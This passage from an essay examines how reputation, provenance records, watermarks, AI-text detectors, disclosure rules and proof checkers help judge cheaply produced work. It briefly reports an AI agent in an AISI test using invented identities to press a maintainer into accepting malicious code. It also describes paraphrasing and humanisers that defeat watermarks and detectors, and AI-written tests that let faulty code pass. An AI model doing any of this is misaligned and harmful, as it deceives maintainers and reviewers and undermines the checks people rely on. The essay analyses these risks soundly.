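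If fixing a paper takes more effort, some authors do it and others don't. Suppose 20% of papers are good, displaying the stamp takes no effort, and fixing a paper takes effort that its author values at 0.30. Three in four papers go to the screen, so the fix has a 75% chance of mattering. If the stamp were worth more than 0.30/0.75 = 0.40, every author with a flagged paper would fix it, and if the stamp were worth less, nobody would. The stamp's value therefore settles at exactly 0.40, which depends on the effort needed to get past the screen and not on how accurate the screen was in trials.

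In Fourie's model, whether a journal reads submissions also affects how much a university's name influences readers. Take two universities whose papers are good 20% and 30% of the time. Among unstamped papers, readers rate the better university's work 8.5 percentage points higher if the journal rejects papers without reading them, but only 3.4 points higher if it screens them. When nobody has read a paper, the missing stamp reveals little, so readers judge the paper by the university's name, even if the journal hides names from its referees. For two strong universities, at 80% and 90%, screening instead widens the gap from 12.1 to 19.6 points.

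Fourie chose the numbers for illustration, so 0.41 is not a practical threshold. The model also assumes that experts never err, but NeurIPS reviewers missed obvious faults in papers they had read. Its assumption that a rejected paper never earns a stamp elsewhere is also unrealistic, since most rejected papers go to another journal. The result about authors who own the tool seems more general. Any check that an author can run privately beforehand becomes weaker evidence, unless passing it requires the work to be good.

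### Articles their supposed authors never wrote

Some journals fabricate articles and publish them under real researchers' names without their approval. In September 2024, a colleague asked Diomidis Spinellis, a professor of software engineering in Athens, about a paper titled "Global Business Strategies in the Digital Age". Spinellis had never seen the paper, which had been published under his name nine months earlier. In *False authorship*, Spinellis (2025) describes how he then downloaded all 220 articles in the journal, the *Global International Journal of Innovative Research*.

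Spinellis examined the 53 articles with the fewest in-text citations and judged that at least 48 were mostly AI-generated. Many carried the names of professors at well-known universities, including two who had died years before. The articles with these professors' names were all among the journal's early papers, including its first five. Spinellis infers that the publisher used the names to make a new journal look respectable and attract real authors, whom it charged $500 an article. Most of the later AI-generated articles were probably meant to lengthen the CVs of people who had agreed to be named.

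The false articles often listed a wrong email address for the professor, so a reader who wrote with a question would not have alerted the victim. Other researchers had cited at least eight of the journal's articles, and a paper in Springer Nature conference proceedings had cited one of its AI-generated papers, which listed a false author. An honest author who cites a false paper unknowingly gives it some of their own credibility.

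Victims with a large audience can act quickly. In April 2026, Eric Topol, a cardiologist with more than a million followers, learned that a digital health journal had published a paper under his name. The paper, the journal and the publisher disappeared within hours of his warning, according to *Identity Theft in Academia* (Dominy, 2026). But the journal had also impersonated the people it listed as editors, and Topol's followers took them for accomplices. One of them, Zarnie Khadjesari, had to defend herself on social media.

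Less famous victims have a harder time. Retraction Watch's *Journal goes dark after impersonating Eric Topol and others* also mentions a publisher that demanded $500 from an impersonated author to retract a paper he hadn't written. A forger who wants the fraud to last would therefore do better to impersonate a respected professor whom few people follow, or one who has died.

Readers can't avoid the problem just by ignoring obscure journals. prorevnews' *Academic journals publishing fake AI generated stories* (2026) reposts an NBC News report about a network of fake journals that had published more than a hundred AI-generated papers. One of the papers appeared on the Google Scholar profile of Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University, beside his real work. The Scientist's *Impersonation Scandals Shake Academic Publishing* reports that an established journal, *Results in Engineering*,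 published a paper under the name of Mohamed Shaaban, an engineer in Taiwan. He found out when the journal wrote to his university address, which nobody had used during submission or review.

### Accounts that build a record to spend it

Someone can build a good record and then abuse it without AI. In the best-known case, a contributor to xz, a compression tool used in many Linux systems, did helpful work for about two years and gained the authority to publish new versions. In early 2024, two versions contained a *backdoor*, a hidden way for an attacker to get into other people's computers. An engineer found it before it spread widely, after noticing that logins had become slightly slow.

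AI makes the early part of such a campaign faster. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* reports that an AI agent called Kai Gritun opened a GitHub account in February 2026 and proposed 103 changes to 95 projects within two weeks. Maintainers of some important projects accepted its work. The security company Socket called this "reputation farming", meaning generating activity to look trustworthy. The accepted changes were harmless and improved the software, according to a CSO Online report reposted on longform.social. The agent also advertised paid services, so it may simply have been looking for customers.

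In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026) suspects that contributors use AI to find and fix problems in projects they have never used, because recruiters look at their GitHub profiles. These contributions are a nuisance for maintainers, not an attack, but they make a dishonest account harder to spot, because a sudden run of small fixes across many projects no longer looks unusual.

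Maintainers had reviewed the changes they accepted, so a record like Kai Gritun's is real evidence that the account can produce sound small changes. It is much weaker evidence of what the account's owner would do with permission to publish a release, when they could do far more damage and gain far more from it. In Friedman and Resnick's model, newcomers earn trust by accepting poor treatment for a while, and AI makes that period easier to get through if a project measures it in contributions.

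Counting years instead of contributions would help only a little. The attacker in the xz case was patient, and Neil describes a contributor whose account had been almost inactive from late 2018 until a couple of weeks earlier. An attacker can also take over an honest person's account. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, points out that the malicious releases in the xz case and the later Shai-Hulud worm attack both came from already trusted developer accounts.

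Chiang argues that new limits on outsiders reduce the number of poor submissions but don't address this problem, and that projects need more reviewers and better control over permissions. That seems right, because if a second person must approve every release, including the founder's, nobody has to predict which trusted account will be misused. Direct review can also work without judging anyone's reputation. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that an AI agent in one of its tests used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept malicious code, and the maintainer examined the code and refused.

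### Why members overspend a shared name

When a whole firm or university shares a name, each member can use it to get work accepted, but one member's careless work damages the name for all of them. Jean Tirole analysed this problem in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996). In his model, outsiders see each member's past behaviour only imperfectly, so they judge a member partly by how the group has behaved.

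Suppose a partner in a consulting firm saves $5,000 worth of time by not checking a report. Somebody has a 10% chance of exposing the errors, which would cost the firm $1 million in lost business. The firm's expected loss is $100,000, so the report is worth checking. But if 1,000 partners share the loss equally, this partner's expected share is $100. Unless the firm punishes partners for skipping checks, the partner gains by skipping this one.

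Deloitte's national firms share a name, but Deloitte states in its letter to the Australian department that they are separate legal entities, each liable only for its own acts. Clients and journalists still treat them as one firm. The Independent discussed the Australian errors in its story about the Canadian plan, although a different national firm had written each report. The Canadian partners don't directly pay for a refund in Canberra, but they can lose clients because of the publicity.

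Recovery is slow because outsiders can't easily tell new members from those who did the damage. Suppose a firm's standards have slipped and only half of its reports are sound. Each year, a tenth of its staff leave, and the firm replaces them with careful people whose reports are sound 95% of the time. After five years, about 68% of the firm's reports are sound. The share doesn't pass 75%, the level at which the judge in the earlier law-firm example would trust a brief unchecked, until the eighth year.

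That is the optimistic version, because newcomers may not stay careful during years in which they get little credit for it. Tirole shows that if outsiders distrust the whole group, a new member has less reputation to protect and may behave as badly as the old ones, which confirms the distrust. A temporary lapse can be enough to start this cycle. It can then continue long after everyone who caused the problem has left, even though the same group could have stayed honest if outsiders had kept trusting it.

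A firm that has submitted invented references could start checking every reference tomorrow, without waiting for its staff to turn over, but clients wouldn't be able to see the change. To recover its reputation sooner than in Tirole's model, the firm would have to publish the results of its checks or let outsiders test samples of its work.

### Records earned before the work changed

A good reputation can also mislead when nobody has abused it. Many people and institutions built their reputations when the effort of producing work still acted as the rough filter Ma describes. Deloitte and Sullivan & Cromwell earned theirs when staff had to find a source before they could cite it, so their reputations are little evidence of how well they check AI output.

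Readers can adjust their trust in a submitter by estimating how likely it is that the submitter now works differently. Suppose an author's papers have been right 95% of the time, but there is a 30% chance that the author now relies on AI in a way that lowers this to 60%. The reader's estimate for the next paper should fall to 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60%, or 84.5%. In Kuhle's example with a checking cost of 0.2, readers trust only authors they expect to be right more than 90% of the time, so they would check this author's next paper.

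One new result can outweigh much of the old record. If the next paper is wrong, the chance that the author has changed methods rises from 30% to 77%, because the new method produces wrong papers eight times as often. The estimated chance that the following paper is right then drops to 68%. If the next paper is right, the chance that the author has changed methods falls only to about 21%, so the reader should check a few more papers before trusting the author again. New checks would also show whether the author's work has improved with AI, as it might.

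### Whether a known name is more careful

People who rely on reputation can fairly reply that a well-known name has more to lose. A famous firm can lose clients for years over one bad report, while an anonymous account can disappear. Other things being equal, the firm should check more carefully.

Deloitte's conduct supports this only in part. Once the errors were public, it apologised, refunded some of the money and had its chief risk officer direct a review, which is more than a throwaway account would do. But the risk to its name did not make staff check the references beforehand. That risk may also have encouraged the firm to play down the problem. Rishniw complained that Deloitte had told the finance department about the AI use but not hers. In Canada, the firm said it "firmly stands behind the recommendations", according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare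 report*.

The argument is weaker when the person who submits the work isn't the one who will suffer for it. Topol had a great deal to lose, but the publisher used his name without asking him. His reputation helped expose the fraud quickly but did not prevent it. Someone who builds up an account in order to abuse it values its good record only until the abuse, and plans to lose that record. Researchers with accepted conference papers do have something to lose, but they usually share the blame with coauthors, and each may assume that another has checked the references.

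As with the fines for lawyers, even a person who would bear the whole loss has little reason to check if nobody is likely to find the mistake. In several of these cases, the errors came out because someone happened to know the subject or the supposed author. Rudge knew the literature on welfare law, and a colleague of Spinellis asked him about a paper he hadn't written. When readers skip a check because the name's owner has so much to lose, errors are less likely to be found, so the owner has less reason to be careful.

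## What provenance records can and cannot show

Readers who saw a paper under Eric Topol's name had no quick way to find out whether he had sent it. A *provenance record* is evidence of who or what made a piece of work, when, and with which tools. It could have shown whether Topol sent the paper, but not whether the paper's claims were true.

A recipient may want to know four things about a submission: who sent it, what made it, whether anyone has altered it since, and whether it is correct. It is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. An editor who learns that AI wrote a paper may conclude that the paper is wrong, and a reader who sees a valid signature may conclude that it is right. The records in common use address only the first three questions:

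| Record | What it can establish | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Which key signed a file, and whether the signed parts have changed | Someone removes it, or signs a false statement |
| Watermark | That a particular company's AI produced some of the content | Paraphrasing or heavy editing destroys it |
| AI-text detector | That the wording resembles AI output | It flags light editing and misses disguised text |
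| Declaration of AI use | What the author admits | Authors forget, misunderstand or lie |
| Identity check | That a real person controls the account | People steal or rent identities |
| Writing log | How the words got into the document | Someone retypes AI output |
| Signed software build | Which source code produced a program | The source code is itself malicious |

### Signing and verifying one file

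Suppose a consulting firm wants its client to be able to confirm that a PDF report is genuine and unchanged. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft, maintains a standard for this. As C2PA describes it, signing takes four steps:

1. The firm's software records statements about the report, such as when someone created it, with which program, and whether AI was involved.
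2. It computes a *hash*, a short string of characters that will almost certainly come out differently if anybody changes the file.
3. It puts the statements and the hash into a *manifest*, and signs the manifest with a private key that only the signer should have.
4. It embeds the signed manifest in the PDF.

The client's software then recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the manifest, and confirms the signature with the matching public key. It also checks whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers. The hashes will differ if somebody changed a figure in the report after signing, but all these checks will pass if an AI system invented the figure before signing.

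The signing key normally belongs to the software or device. C2PA's core standard leaves out people's identities to protect their privacy, although extensions can add them. A valid signature may therefore show only that a particular program exported the report, not which consultant wrote it or whether anyone read it.

Signatures also fail in more ordinary ways. Anyone can strip the manifest from a file, and verification software isn't required to check whether the issuer has cancelled the signer's certificate. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Months after Nikon cancelled the camera's certificate in November 2025, one of Adobe's tools still reported the signature as valid, while another approved tool reported it as invalid. In a separate test, an image from an Arizona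 government pilot passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. This is a serious drawback for research papers and court records, which people may need to verify decades later.

Better rules could fix most of these faults, but they would not stop a signer from leaving something out. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) signed watermarked AI-generated images with manifests that mentioned only editing in a photo program. The signatures were valid because C2PA's standard does not require signers to declare that AI made an image. Checking the manifest against the watermark exposed the contradiction in every test case, but this works only while the watermark survives.

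Text is harder to sign than images because people copy it out of the file. C2PA's newer methods can hide a provenance record (a manifest) in plain text as invisible characters that survive copying and pasting, according to the *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. Anyone who retypes the text or deletes those characters still loses the record. This use of the characters also violates the Unicode standard, which most software follows for text, according to a document on the Unicode Consortium's *embedded metadata in plain text* page.

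### Watermarks in text

A watermark is part of the content itself, so it can survive when the metadata is lost. In one common method for text, a secret rule divides the possible next words into two lists, and the AI slightly favours one of them. Suppose ordinary writing takes half its words from the favoured list and watermarked writing takes 70%. A 200-word watermarked text would then contain 140 favoured words, compared with about 100 expected by chance, a difference of 5.7 standard deviations. A 50-word text would contain 35 instead of 25, a difference of only 2.8 standard deviations, which is below a typical detection threshold of four. Paraphrasing replaces the favoured words and brings their share back towards half.

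Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tested three watermarking methods, including an open-source version of Google's SynthID. Only one of the 200 paraphrased texts whose originals the detectors had recognised still carried a detectable watermark. But the detectors had missed 70–83% of the watermarked texts before paraphrasing, so the settings were probably poor, and the test used only 30 original texts per method. SynthID did better in a larger benchmark that Tamim and Khan cite, detecting 99.8% of untouched texts and 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. *VOW* (2026) tested watermarks against paraphrasing by a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and none remained reliably detectable.

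Detection works better for images. Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public on 6 October 2026, and it recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) cites Google's own test of a related image watermark, in which the detector caught 99.72% of marked images even after the most damaging changes, with false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked ones. The public site accepts images, video and audio but not text, so it is of little use to a judge checking a brief or an editor checking a manuscript. Failing to find a mark also proves little, because another company's model may have made the file.

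### What AI-text detectors measure

Detectors look for wording typical of AI and work without help from the company that made the model. They are now quite accurate when a text is entirely human-written or entirely AI-written. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two leading detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human texts and a set of AI texts, and neither made a mistake. With only 200 human texts, though, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, a server that received 40,000 human-written papers a month would wrongly flag about 600 of them as AI-written.

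Most authors who use AI fall somewhere between the two extremes. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, started with 642 published abstracts, had an AI model rewrite them in several ways, and then ran the results through a "humaniser", software that disguises AI text. These are the shares that each detector flagged:

| Abstracts | Pangram | GPTZero |
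|---|---|---|
| Originals from 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Originals from 2023–25 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| 2023–25 abstracts that AI had polished | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| 2023–25 abstracts that AI wrote from the article | 97.3% | 85.1% |
| All AI versions from 2023–25 after the humaniser | 3.4% | 3.9% |

An author who had AI improve an abstract was therefore far more likely to trigger a detector than one who had AI write it and then disguised the result. The polishing prompt allowed substantial rewriting, so an author who used AI only to correct grammar would probably be flagged less often. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts and 2% of chemistry ones. Nobody knows how many of those authors had used AI, so the difference may not be an error, but an editor who applied one cutoff to every field would take a risk.

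A detector's false alarm rate depends heavily on the cutoff for flagging a text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false alarms when it counted only essays that GPTZero labelled "AI", but about ten times as many when it also counted "mixed" essays and low-confidence results. Detectors are still useful for estimating how much AI writing a journal receives, as Gartenberg and colleagues did, because a modest error rate matters less in an average. Rejecting a particular author's paper on the same evidence is much harder to defend.

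### What authors admit

Journals can simply ask authors whether they used AI, but few papers disclose it. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, studied 5,114 journals and found that about 70% had policies on AI, nearly all of which required disclosure. Of the 75,172 papers they searched that were published since 2023, only 76, or 0.1%, disclosed AI help with the writing. AI use had grown about as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one.

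The 0.1% may be too low, because the search covered only the methods and acknowledgements sections. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) searched more widely and found disclosures in 1.1% of engineering articles from 2024 and 3.7% from 2025. Most were in Elsevier journals, which ask for a separate declaration. In computer science, *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found disclosures in 40% of papers accepted by the language-technology conference EMNLP in 2025 and in 64% of submissions to ICLR 2026. The wide range suggests that disclosure depends heavily on how prominently a venue asks for it, although computer scientists may also be more comfortable admitting that they use AI.

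Requiring disclosure still leaves many gaps in provenance records. The American Association for Cancer Research found signs of AI in 23% of the abstracts submitted to its journals in 2024. Price (2025) reports in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* that fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed using AI, though disclosure was mandatory.

Declarations and detectors also pick out largely different papers. Among the economics papers in *AI and the research assistant* (2026), about one in eight of those a detector flagged disclosed AI use, and the detector flagged about one in seven of those that disclosed it. Some of the mismatch doesn't suggest dishonesty, because an economist who used AI to clean data or write code may have written every sentence of the paper. But the mismatch means editors can't use either method to confirm the other.

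Authors have reasons not to disclose their use of AI. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that journals rarely explain how they treat a disclosure, so authors may fear that it will count against a well-written paper. The fear is reasonable, since Zhu and Molnar's participants judged people harshly when they knew that AI had written an email. If editors do the same, authors who disclose their use of AI will fare worse than those who hide it.

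The disclosures authors do make contain little that would help an editor decide what to check. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that most were about polishing text or editing code, while the researchers they surveyed thought it more important to disclose AI-generated hypotheses or synthetic data. Authors declared responsibility for the AI-assisted work in only 2% of the EMNLP statements and 23% of the ICLR ones.

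In a February 2026 discussion at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, Carpenter suggested adding two boxes for authors to fill in when they submit draft standards (*AI disclosure*, 2026). One would record whether they had used AI, and the other whether they had personally verified what it produced. The second is much closer to what a recipient needs to know. But another participant, Christian Hopps, doubted that people who submit work they haven't read would admit it, and curl's experience with its own disclosure question supports him. As with lawyers' certificates, a false answer could still justify a penalty later.

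### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output, including text, so that software can detect it. The marking must be as reliable and robust as is technically feasible, but current methods are not very reliable or robust for paraphrased text. The requirement does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 50, but the European Commission later proposed more time for systems already on the market.

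Article 50 also requires organisations to disclose that AI generated a text if they publish it to inform the public about matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. This sensibly avoids labelling every newspaper article that involved a chatbot. But it also means organisations can substitute a review process and a responsible name for the label, and Deloitte had both when it delivered its report in Australia.

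California's AI Transparency Act applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and offer a free tool for detecting it. Tamim and Khan note that the disclosure is meant to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". A 2025 amendment moved the start date to 2 August 2026. The law doesn't cover text, so it doesn't directly apply to AI-written papers, bug reports or briefs.

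### Identity checks, writing logs and signed software

Many journals ask authors for an ORCID, a permanent number that distinguishes a researcher from others with the same name. Anyone can register for one, so the number alone proves little. An ORCID profile is better evidence when a university or publisher has added a confirmed job or paper to it. STM, an association of academic publishers, has proposed a framework in which journals choose among several kinds of evidence, such as an institutional login, confirmed entries in an ORCID profile or an official identity document.

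Such checks would make it harder to submit a paper under a stranger's name to an honest journal. They would not help if the journal itself were the forger. They also would not stop a real researcher from selling the use of their name to a paper mill, because the researcher can pass every identity check.

Writing logs record how a document was produced. Grammarly, for example, offers a feature that distinguishes text a writer typed from text they pasted or generated with AI. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts and revision histories before accusing anyone, and these records could help a student who has been wrongly accused. But someone can retype a chatbot's answer, and software can imitate the pauses and corrections of a person typing, so a log is better at clearing an honest writer than at catching a determined cheat. *Disclosure is not documentation* proposes documenting AI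 use throughout a research project, which could give a reader more information than either a keystroke log or a sentence at the end of the paper.

In software, a build service can compile a program from its public source code and sign a statement of which version it used. This would have made the xz attack harder, because the attacker hid part of the backdoor in a release archive instead of the public source. But the attacker also had permission to change the public source, and had signed the malicious releases with a genuine key. Users who verified the signature would have correctly concluded that the releases came from a trusted maintainer.

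Some projects also label code that involved AI. Under the Linux kernel's guidelines, contributors should name the tool in an "Assisted-by" line, and a human must still sign off on the change. In a message that Carpenter quotes, Hopps reported that developers of the routing software FRR had chosen to disregard AI use when deciding whether to accept code. They review every change before merging it, so they can judge the code itself. That seems right as long as they have the time. Maintainers who can't review everything may want the label to help them decide what to review first.

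### Why a valid record leads back to reputation

A valid record connects a submission to a person, firm or tool. To judge from the record whether the work is correct, the recipient still has to know how reliable that source is. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of signatures and watermarks, likewise states that validated provenance does not prove that content is true, and that how far to trust it depends on how far one trusts the signer.

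Suppose a well-known professor's papers are right 95% of the time, but one in ten papers that arrive under the professor's name is a forgery, and forgeries are right 20% of the time. A reader who can't tell them apart should expect a paper under that name to be right 87.5% of the time. If a signature rules out forgeries, the figure rises to 95%. For an unknown author whom nobody impersonates and whose papers are right half the time, the figure is 50% with or without a signature.

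Better provenance can lead people to check less. In Kuhle's example with a checking cost of 0.2, readers trust an author's work without a check only if it is more than 90% likely to be correct. They would check the professor's unsigned papers and stop checking the signed ones. This is a reasonable way to save time, and it leaves readers better off on average, but they would no longer catch the 5% of the professor's papers that are wrong.

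The more reliable benefit of a verified identity is that it makes penalties harder to evade. Reporters whom curl banned for careless work could open new accounts, but a ban tied to a verified identity would still have applied to them. Even then, a penalty deters careless work only if somebody is likely to find the errors.

### Records of what someone checked

Some records describe the content itself, and these are the best counterexample to the argument so far. If an independent service runs a project's tests on a proposed change and signs a log showing that all of them passed, the maintainer has evidence about the code regardless of who wrote it.

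This can help a newcomer a great deal. Suppose half of newcomers' changes are sound, all sound changes pass the tests, and the tests catch 80% of faulty ones. A change that passes then has an 83% chance of being sound, even though the newcomer has no reputation. If contributors use AI to adjust faulty changes until most of them pass, so that the tests catch only 40%, the chance falls to about 63%. That is still better than the 50% chance before testing, but a maintainer who still assumed 83% would trust too many changes.

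The signature on the log stops the contributor from inventing the results. The maintainers still have to trust the testing service and need to know who wrote the tests, because a contributor's AI system can write both a faulty function and a test that expects the wrong answer. If the maintainers wrote the tests and can easily run them again, they hardly need the signature. A signature also adds little to a formal proof that Lean can verify, although a person must still confirm that the formal statement means what the author claims.

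Data from scientific instruments are even harder to check. A microscope that signs its images could stop an author from editing them later or substituting AI-generated ones, but it could not show that the sample on the slide was the one described in the paper. *Signing Right Away* (2026) points out that signing software on an untrusted device will sign whatever data it receives, including a fake video. Building the signing into the sensor partly solves this problem, but a camera with secure hardware can still photograph a fake image on a screen.

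A legal database could sign a list of which cases a lawyer opened and when. With such a list, Wilner, the special master in *Lacey*, would have seen at once that some of the cited cases were not on it. But a lawyer can open a case without reading it, so the list would be weak evidence that the brief described the cases correctly.

Records of checks are more useful than records of origin, and they can partly replace the author's reputation. They replace more of it when the check tested the claim that matters and the recipient can repeat the check. A recipient who can't repeat it has to rely on the reputation of the laboratory, testing service or database that kept the record instead of the author's.

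### Summaries of papers that share one model's errors

Provenance can also help readers who never look at individual papers. A reader with too many papers to read may ask an AI system to summarize the literature on a question. In Kuhle's model, the summary gives the majority view. Errors in carefully written papers are independent, so the majority of these papers tends to be correct. Papers that simply adopt an AI system's answer are either all correct or all wrong.

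Suppose careful papers are right 80% of the time, and 600 of 1,000 papers copy the same wrong answer from an AI. Of the other 400, 320 are right and 80 are wrong, so the wrong answer wins by 680 to 320. If only 300 had copied it, the right answer would have won by 560 to 440. In general, if careful papers are right with probability *q*, the summary becomes only as reliable as the AI once the share of copied papers exceeds 1 − 1/(2*q*), which is 37.5% here.

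If the summarising system can identify the copied papers, it can count each as only a fraction *w* of a paper. When copied papers make up a share *s* of the literature, the summary stays correct as long as

*sw*/(*sw* + 1 − *s*) < 1 − 1/(2*q*).

*w* has to be below 0.4 when 60% of papers are copied, and below about 0.07 when 90% are. As writing becomes nearly effortless, copied papers make up almost the whole literature, and the system has to ignore them almost completely. Kuhle concludes that provenance then becomes the information a summary needs, and that reputation returns through the weights.

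Current declarations would probably not be good enough for this. If the system discarded every paper that declared AI use, more than 60% of the 600 copied papers would have to declare it before the right answer won. If half of the careful papers also declared AI use, because their authors had used it for help with their English, the system would discard many correct papers too, so more than 80% of the copied papers would have to declare it.

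A useful label would distinguish authors who adopted an AI's answer from those who did their own work and had AI improve the prose. AI-text detectors can't make this distinction, and most declarations leave it out. Naming the model would also help, but papers whose authors used different models may still share errors. Kuhle cites a study of more than 350 language models in which, on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time.

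### Privacy and the burden on outsiders

Provenance records can reveal identities and information that people have good reasons to keep private. A security researcher may want to stay anonymous for fear of a lawsuit from the company whose software has a flaw. A lawyer's drafting log could reveal confidential advice, and a scientist's early drafts may contain ideas that a rival could use. Even where nothing is secret, many people would write worse if they knew an editor might later see every false start.

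Optional records may not stay optional. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that C2PA data is so easy to strip that it will deter nobody unless recipients treat missing data as suspicious. Honest people would then need to attach a record to everything they make. C2PA says it doesn't want to create two classes of media, but it answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust files without credentials.

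In research, that suspicion would fall mostly on people who already have little standing. A university can give its staff a verified login, suitable software and help when a signature fails. An independent researcher has to arrange all of this alone, and someone with an old computer or no accepted identity document may not manage it. Authors who write in a second language also have more reason to use AI, and so more to declare. If editors penalise the declaration, provenance rules could take away some of the benefit those authors get from AI.

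Journals and software projects can reduce the burden by asking only for information they will use. A maintainer who runs every demonstration doesn't need a reporter's legal name, but the staff of a server that enforces a one-year ban need to know whether a banned author has come back. A separate body could verify each person once and give them a permanent pseudonym, much like the anonymous identifier that Friedman and Resnick proposed. Staff could then recognise repeat offenders, and independent researchers could build a record without naming an employer. The verifying body would have to protect the link between pseudonyms and real names, and offer another way to verify people who lack the usual documents.

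## Cheaper checks, fees and audits as alternatives to reputation

A recipient who can easily test a submission has little need to know who sent it. Mathematics has come closest to this, because anyone can run a proof checker such as Lean on a formal proof and get the same result whether a famous professor or a stranger wrote it.

### What a proof checker settles

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its AI system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open for more than 15 years. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it.

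Scott Aaronson, who posed the problem with Andris Ambainis, had not yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026). His reasons for believing it anyway were that it had a Lean certificate and that human experts had gone through it and understood it. Neither reason depends on PSI's reputation, although the second depends on the experts' reputation.

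An earlier proof of the same conjecture, announced in 2019 by the mathematicians Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein, turned out to be wrong. The only reasons to trust the 19-page proof had been who wrote it and how it was written. Aaronson (2019), in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, told readers about it before he had studied it carefully, and said it looked approachable and clear.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. The conjecture is about polynomials whose inputs are 0s and 1s and whose values stay between 0 and 1. The *influence* of an input is the average, over all cases, of the squared change in the polynomial's value from flipping that input. In PSI's example, 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃, flipping *x*₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping *x*₁ changes the value by 0.2 half the time, so its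 influence is 0.02. If *v* is the variance of the polynomial and *d* its degree, the conjecture says that there is one number *c* such that every polynomial of this kind has an input with influence at least (*v*/*d*)^*c*.

If the person writing the Lean version lets *c* differ from one polynomial to the next, the statement becomes trivial. Any polynomial that varies has an input with some influence, and *v*/*d* is never more than 1/4, so a large enough *c* makes (*v*/*d*)^*c* smaller than that influence. Lean would accept a proof of this trivial statement as readily as a proof of the real conjecture, so someone who knows the field has to read the formal statement and its definitions. That usually takes far less time than following the proof, but other readers still have to trust the person who did the reading.

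People also have to judge what a theorem means and whether it matters. After PSI's announcement, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told his 137,000 followers on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum speedup, which he had already expected not to exist, and doesn't affect the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers. Readers who can't follow the mathematics have to decide which professor to believe, and the Lean certificate doesn't help them. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that an AI proof in his own field is correct, partly because he has heard of a Lean version, but he doesn't think the problem is among the field's most important.

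### Blueprints

Most research can't be turned into a formal proof, but researchers could borrow part of the way formal proofs are written. Lean users often plan a long proof with leanblueprint, a tool that breaks it into a graph of smaller statements and tracks which ones Lean has checked. Contributors can then work on one statement without following the rest of the proof.

Ma proposes similar "blueprints" for research in general. The author enters each claim, assumption and piece of evidence as a separate item and links it to the claims it supports. A reviewer can open a single claim, see what it rests on, and attach an objection there. Ma's prototype also warns about obvious gaps, such as a claim the author has marked as supported but not linked to any support.

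A blueprint saves time overall only if enough people check the paper. If it takes the author ten hours and shortens each check from four hours to three, it saves time only when more than ten people do so. A journal with three referees might still want a blueprint, because referees' time is scarcer than authors'.

Ma expects AI agents to do much of the writing of blueprints. That would make blueprints easier to adopt, but an author could then submit a tidy blueprint of an argument they had never thought through. Ma accepts that people can game blueprints, and that an author can bury the hard part of an argument in one vague item. But the author has still committed to specific links, which a reviewer can test one at a time. Ma hypothesizes that blueprints save reviewers time, which needs to be tested in a trial where some referees get blueprints and others don't.

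### How good AI referees are

AI can also do the reviewing. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They took the reviews by the journals' own referees and new reviews by three AI models, and split them into 2,960 separate criticisms. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct and significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

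GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure that combines the three judgements, compared with 48.2% for the best human referee of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the best human. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best humans did, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. About a quarter of the problems they raised were ones no human had mentioned.

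The comparison somewhat favours the AI models. Kim and colleagues told them to make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews contained almost nine on average, so the humans had more room for minor points that lowered their scores. All 82 papers ended up in good journals, so the study can't show how well AI would recognise a worthless paper, which is the task an overloaded editor most needs help with.

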